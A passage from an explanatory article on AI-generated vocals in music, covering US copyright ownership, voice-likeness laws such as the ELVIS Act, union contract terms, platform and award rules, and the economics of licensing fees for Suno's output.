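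People can still own what they contribute themselves. If someone gives an AI tool their own melody or lyrics and these remain recognisable in the output, they keep the copyright in that part. They can also own a creative arrangement of AI material, though not the material itself. A producer who makes a dance track around a generated vocal can therefore probably own the music they wrote and their arrangement, but not the generated vocal.

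| Part of the track | Who made it | Who owns it in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Beat and backing | Producer | Producer |
| Lyrics | Producer or co-writer | Whoever wrote them |
| Vocal melody supplied as MIDI | Producer | Producer, if it survives in the output |
| Vocal melody invented by the generator | Software | Nobody |
| Sound of the generated vocal | Software | Nobody |
| Way the vocal is cut up and layered | Producer | Producer, but only the arrangement |

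If the software also wrote the words and the tune, another producer could in principle extract the vocal and put it over a different beat without infringing anything. If Diplo wrote the words, copying the vocal would infringe his copyright in the lyrics. Hiring a session singer under contract avoids the problem, because the performance is a human work and the singer can sign over the rights to it. Suno's terms can give a subscriber permission to sell a song, but no company can create a copyright by contract.

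Vocals made with voice conversion have a stronger claim to copyright because a person sings the original. The Copyright Office registered "Where That Came From", a 2024 single by the country singer Randy Travis, who has had limited speech since a stroke. Another singer, James Dupré, recorded the song, and software made his voice sound like Travis's. The Office treated the AI as a tool, not as the source of the expression. A producer who sings a guide vocal and converts it can probably claim the performance.

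Courts have so far supported the basic rule. In March 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had named his software as the sole author of a picture, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal a year later. Thaler claimed no creative role for himself, so the case doesn't settle how much human work is enough. A lawsuit by the artist Jason Allen, who used at least 624 prompts to make a prize-winning image, is much closer to Diplo's situation.

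It is doubtful that copyright's requirement of a human author matters much in practice. Nobody can tell by listening to a finished record which parts its producer could defend in court, and a rival who wants an AI vocal can generate a new one more easily than copy an existing one. The rule matters more to publishers and labels, whose business is owning songs, and it probably explains some of the caution about AI demos in Nashville. It gives musicians some protection by making an AI singer a slightly worse deal, but it is much older than their campaigns against AI.

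### Voices that resemble somebody, and voices that don't

Copyright covers recordings and songs but not the sound of a voice. Tennessee tried to fill this gap with the ELVIS Act, which took effect in July 2024. It gives every individual a property right in their voice, defined as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether real or simulated. People can also sue distributors of software whose primary purpose is to imitate particular people without permission.

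The NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress, would create a similar right nationwide. It covers "digital replicas", which are realistic computer-generated versions of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. Online services would have to remove unauthorised replicas after a complaint. The bill makes exceptions for uses such as news and parody.

Both would help a singer in Jorja Smith's position if she could show that listeners identify the voice on "I Run" as hers. Neither would cover a voice that listeners can't attribute to a particular singer. If Suno generates such a voice, no individual has a right in it, even though thousands of real singers' recordings went into the training. This kind of vocal suits a producer who wants an uncredited chorus.

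These laws also help famous singers more than session singers. The ELVIS Act formally protects both, but a demo singer would have much more trouble proving a case. A court can ask the public whether a vocal sounds like SZA, but hardly anyone could recognize a demo singer who has recorded two thousand songs that the public never heard.

The Act may not apply to the Nashville songwriters who send stars demos in synthetic versions of the stars' own voices. It mainly targets people who make an imitation available to the public, and a demo sent privately to the star's team is arguably not public. A star who dislikes the practice can decline the song, but the demo singers who used to be hired for this work can't do anything about it.

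### Union contracts

SAG-AFTRA, best known as the actors' union, also represents singers on records. In 2024 it agreed on AI terms with the major labels for the Sound Recordings Code, a contract due to run until the end of 2026. Under the contract, "artist", "singer" and "royalty artist" can refer only to humans. Before releasing a recording with a digital replica of a singer's voice, a label must get clear consent, give details of the intended use and pay at least a minimum amount.

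These are real gains, and the union won them without stopping anybody from using AI. A label can't record a session singer once and then generate more performances in the same voice without paying the singer. But the consent rule applies only to replicas of people. Under the terms the union announced, a label that uses a new synthetic voice owes nothing to the singer it would otherwise have hired, and the definition of "singer" doesn't require it to hire one.

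The contract also binds only the companies that sign it. Such agreements usually don't cover a Nashville songwriter who pays a friend to sing a demo at home, or one who stops paying the friend and subscribes to Suno. The contract therefore gives the least protection to the jobs that AI threatens most. To protect them, the union would need a different kind of term, such as one requiring labels to pay into a fund whenever they release a synthetic vocal. The fund would resemble the one Petrillo won in 1944, and payment wouldn't depend on showing whose voice the software had copied.

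### Streaming services, radio, charts and the Grammys

Rules on AI vocals vary widely between services, and most concern disclosure or impersonation. In September 2025, Spotify announced that it would allow imitations of an artist's voice only with the artist's permission. It also backed an industry standard for declaring in the credits whether AI made the vocals, the instruments or something else. By then, Deezer was already labelling AI music and keeping it out of its recommendations. Spotify and Apple have since announced their own labels.

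In January 2026 the music store Bandcamp banned music made wholly or substantially by AI. The American radio company iHeartMedia promised in late 2025 not to play AI music with synthetic vocalists presented as human. Taken literally, that promise could exclude a Diplo track if he presented its AI-generated lead vocal as a human singer's, even if he made everything else himself.

"Jag vet, du är inte min" topped Spotify's Swedish chart in January 2026, but the industry body that compiles the country's official chart excluded the song because it was mainly AI-generated. Its makers objected that people had written it and directed the software. They kept their streams and royalties but lost the publicity of an official hit, which is a fairly typical result of such rules.

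The Grammy rules deal most directly with the kind of record Diplo described. In 2023 the Recording Academy, which runs the awards, decided that only human creators can win and that their contribution must be meaningful in the category they enter. Its chief executive, Harvey Mason Jr., said a song with an AI vocal could compete for a songwriting award if a person wrote it, but only a human performer could win a performance award.

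All of these rules depend on someone knowing that the vocal is AI. Detectors may miss a single synthetic voice in a human mix, so in practice the rules are strictest for people who disclose using one.

In September, Universal sued DistroKid, a distributor that delivers songs to streaming services, accusing it of flooding platforms with AI "slop" and distributing altered copies of Universal's recordings. Universal said the case was not about clearly labelled AI music. DistroKid called the claim that it lacks adequate filtering "flat-out wrong" and asked the court on 4 December to dismiss the case (Boles, 2026, *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit*). If distributors start checking uploads to avoid being sued, they could limit AI music more than a chart rule can.

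### Has fighting AI been a waste of time?

The "Say No to Suno" open letter of February 2026 was the most explicit attempt to stop Suno. In it, artists' representatives urged the music business to reject the company and argued that its output dilutes the royalties of the musicians whose work it trained on. Suno released its Voices feature the next month, raised $400 million in June and signed a deal with BMG in August. If the letter was meant to isolate the company, it failed, though it may have discouraged some musicians from using Suno or made other labels more cautious.

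On this evidence, Diplo was right that objecting would not make the software go away. Suno's tools are better than they were in March, and the Munich injunction covers only six songs. Even the most powerful opponents mostly want to be paid. DW's *German court rules that AI music firm violated copyrights* (2026) quotes GEMA's chief executive, Tobias Holzmüller, as saying that the aim was to negotiate a licence, not to "clear Suno from the face of the earth".

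Resistance to AI music has achieved a good deal, though Diplo said that musicians were wasting a year by objecting. Suno built its early models without asking permission, but it now has licences from Warner and BMG. Within nine months of Diplo's interview, it had replaced the models he was probably using with ones it says it trained on licensed music. Udio stopped offering downloads. A producer who uses an AI vocal in 2026 has to think about disclosure, recommendations and awards, which were minor concerns in 2024.

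The gains have gone mostly to people who own recordings and songs, though, and higher licence fees might not save a single session singer's job. Holzmüller would like to put a price on each AI song, high enough that human music can compete. He says that Suno's users generate about 7 million songs a day. A fee of ten cents a song would raise

7,000,000 × $0.10 × 365 ≈ $256 million a year,

which would be a substantial new income for rights holders. But a producer who generated forty takes of a chorus would pay an extra $4. To make those forty takes cost as much as a singer who charges $300, the fee would have to be $7.50 a song, and most of the amateurs who use Suno for fun would presumably stop long before that. A licence could charge much more for commercial releases than for private use, which would put the cost on producers like Diplo, but it would still raise money for singers only if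 their contracts gave them a share.
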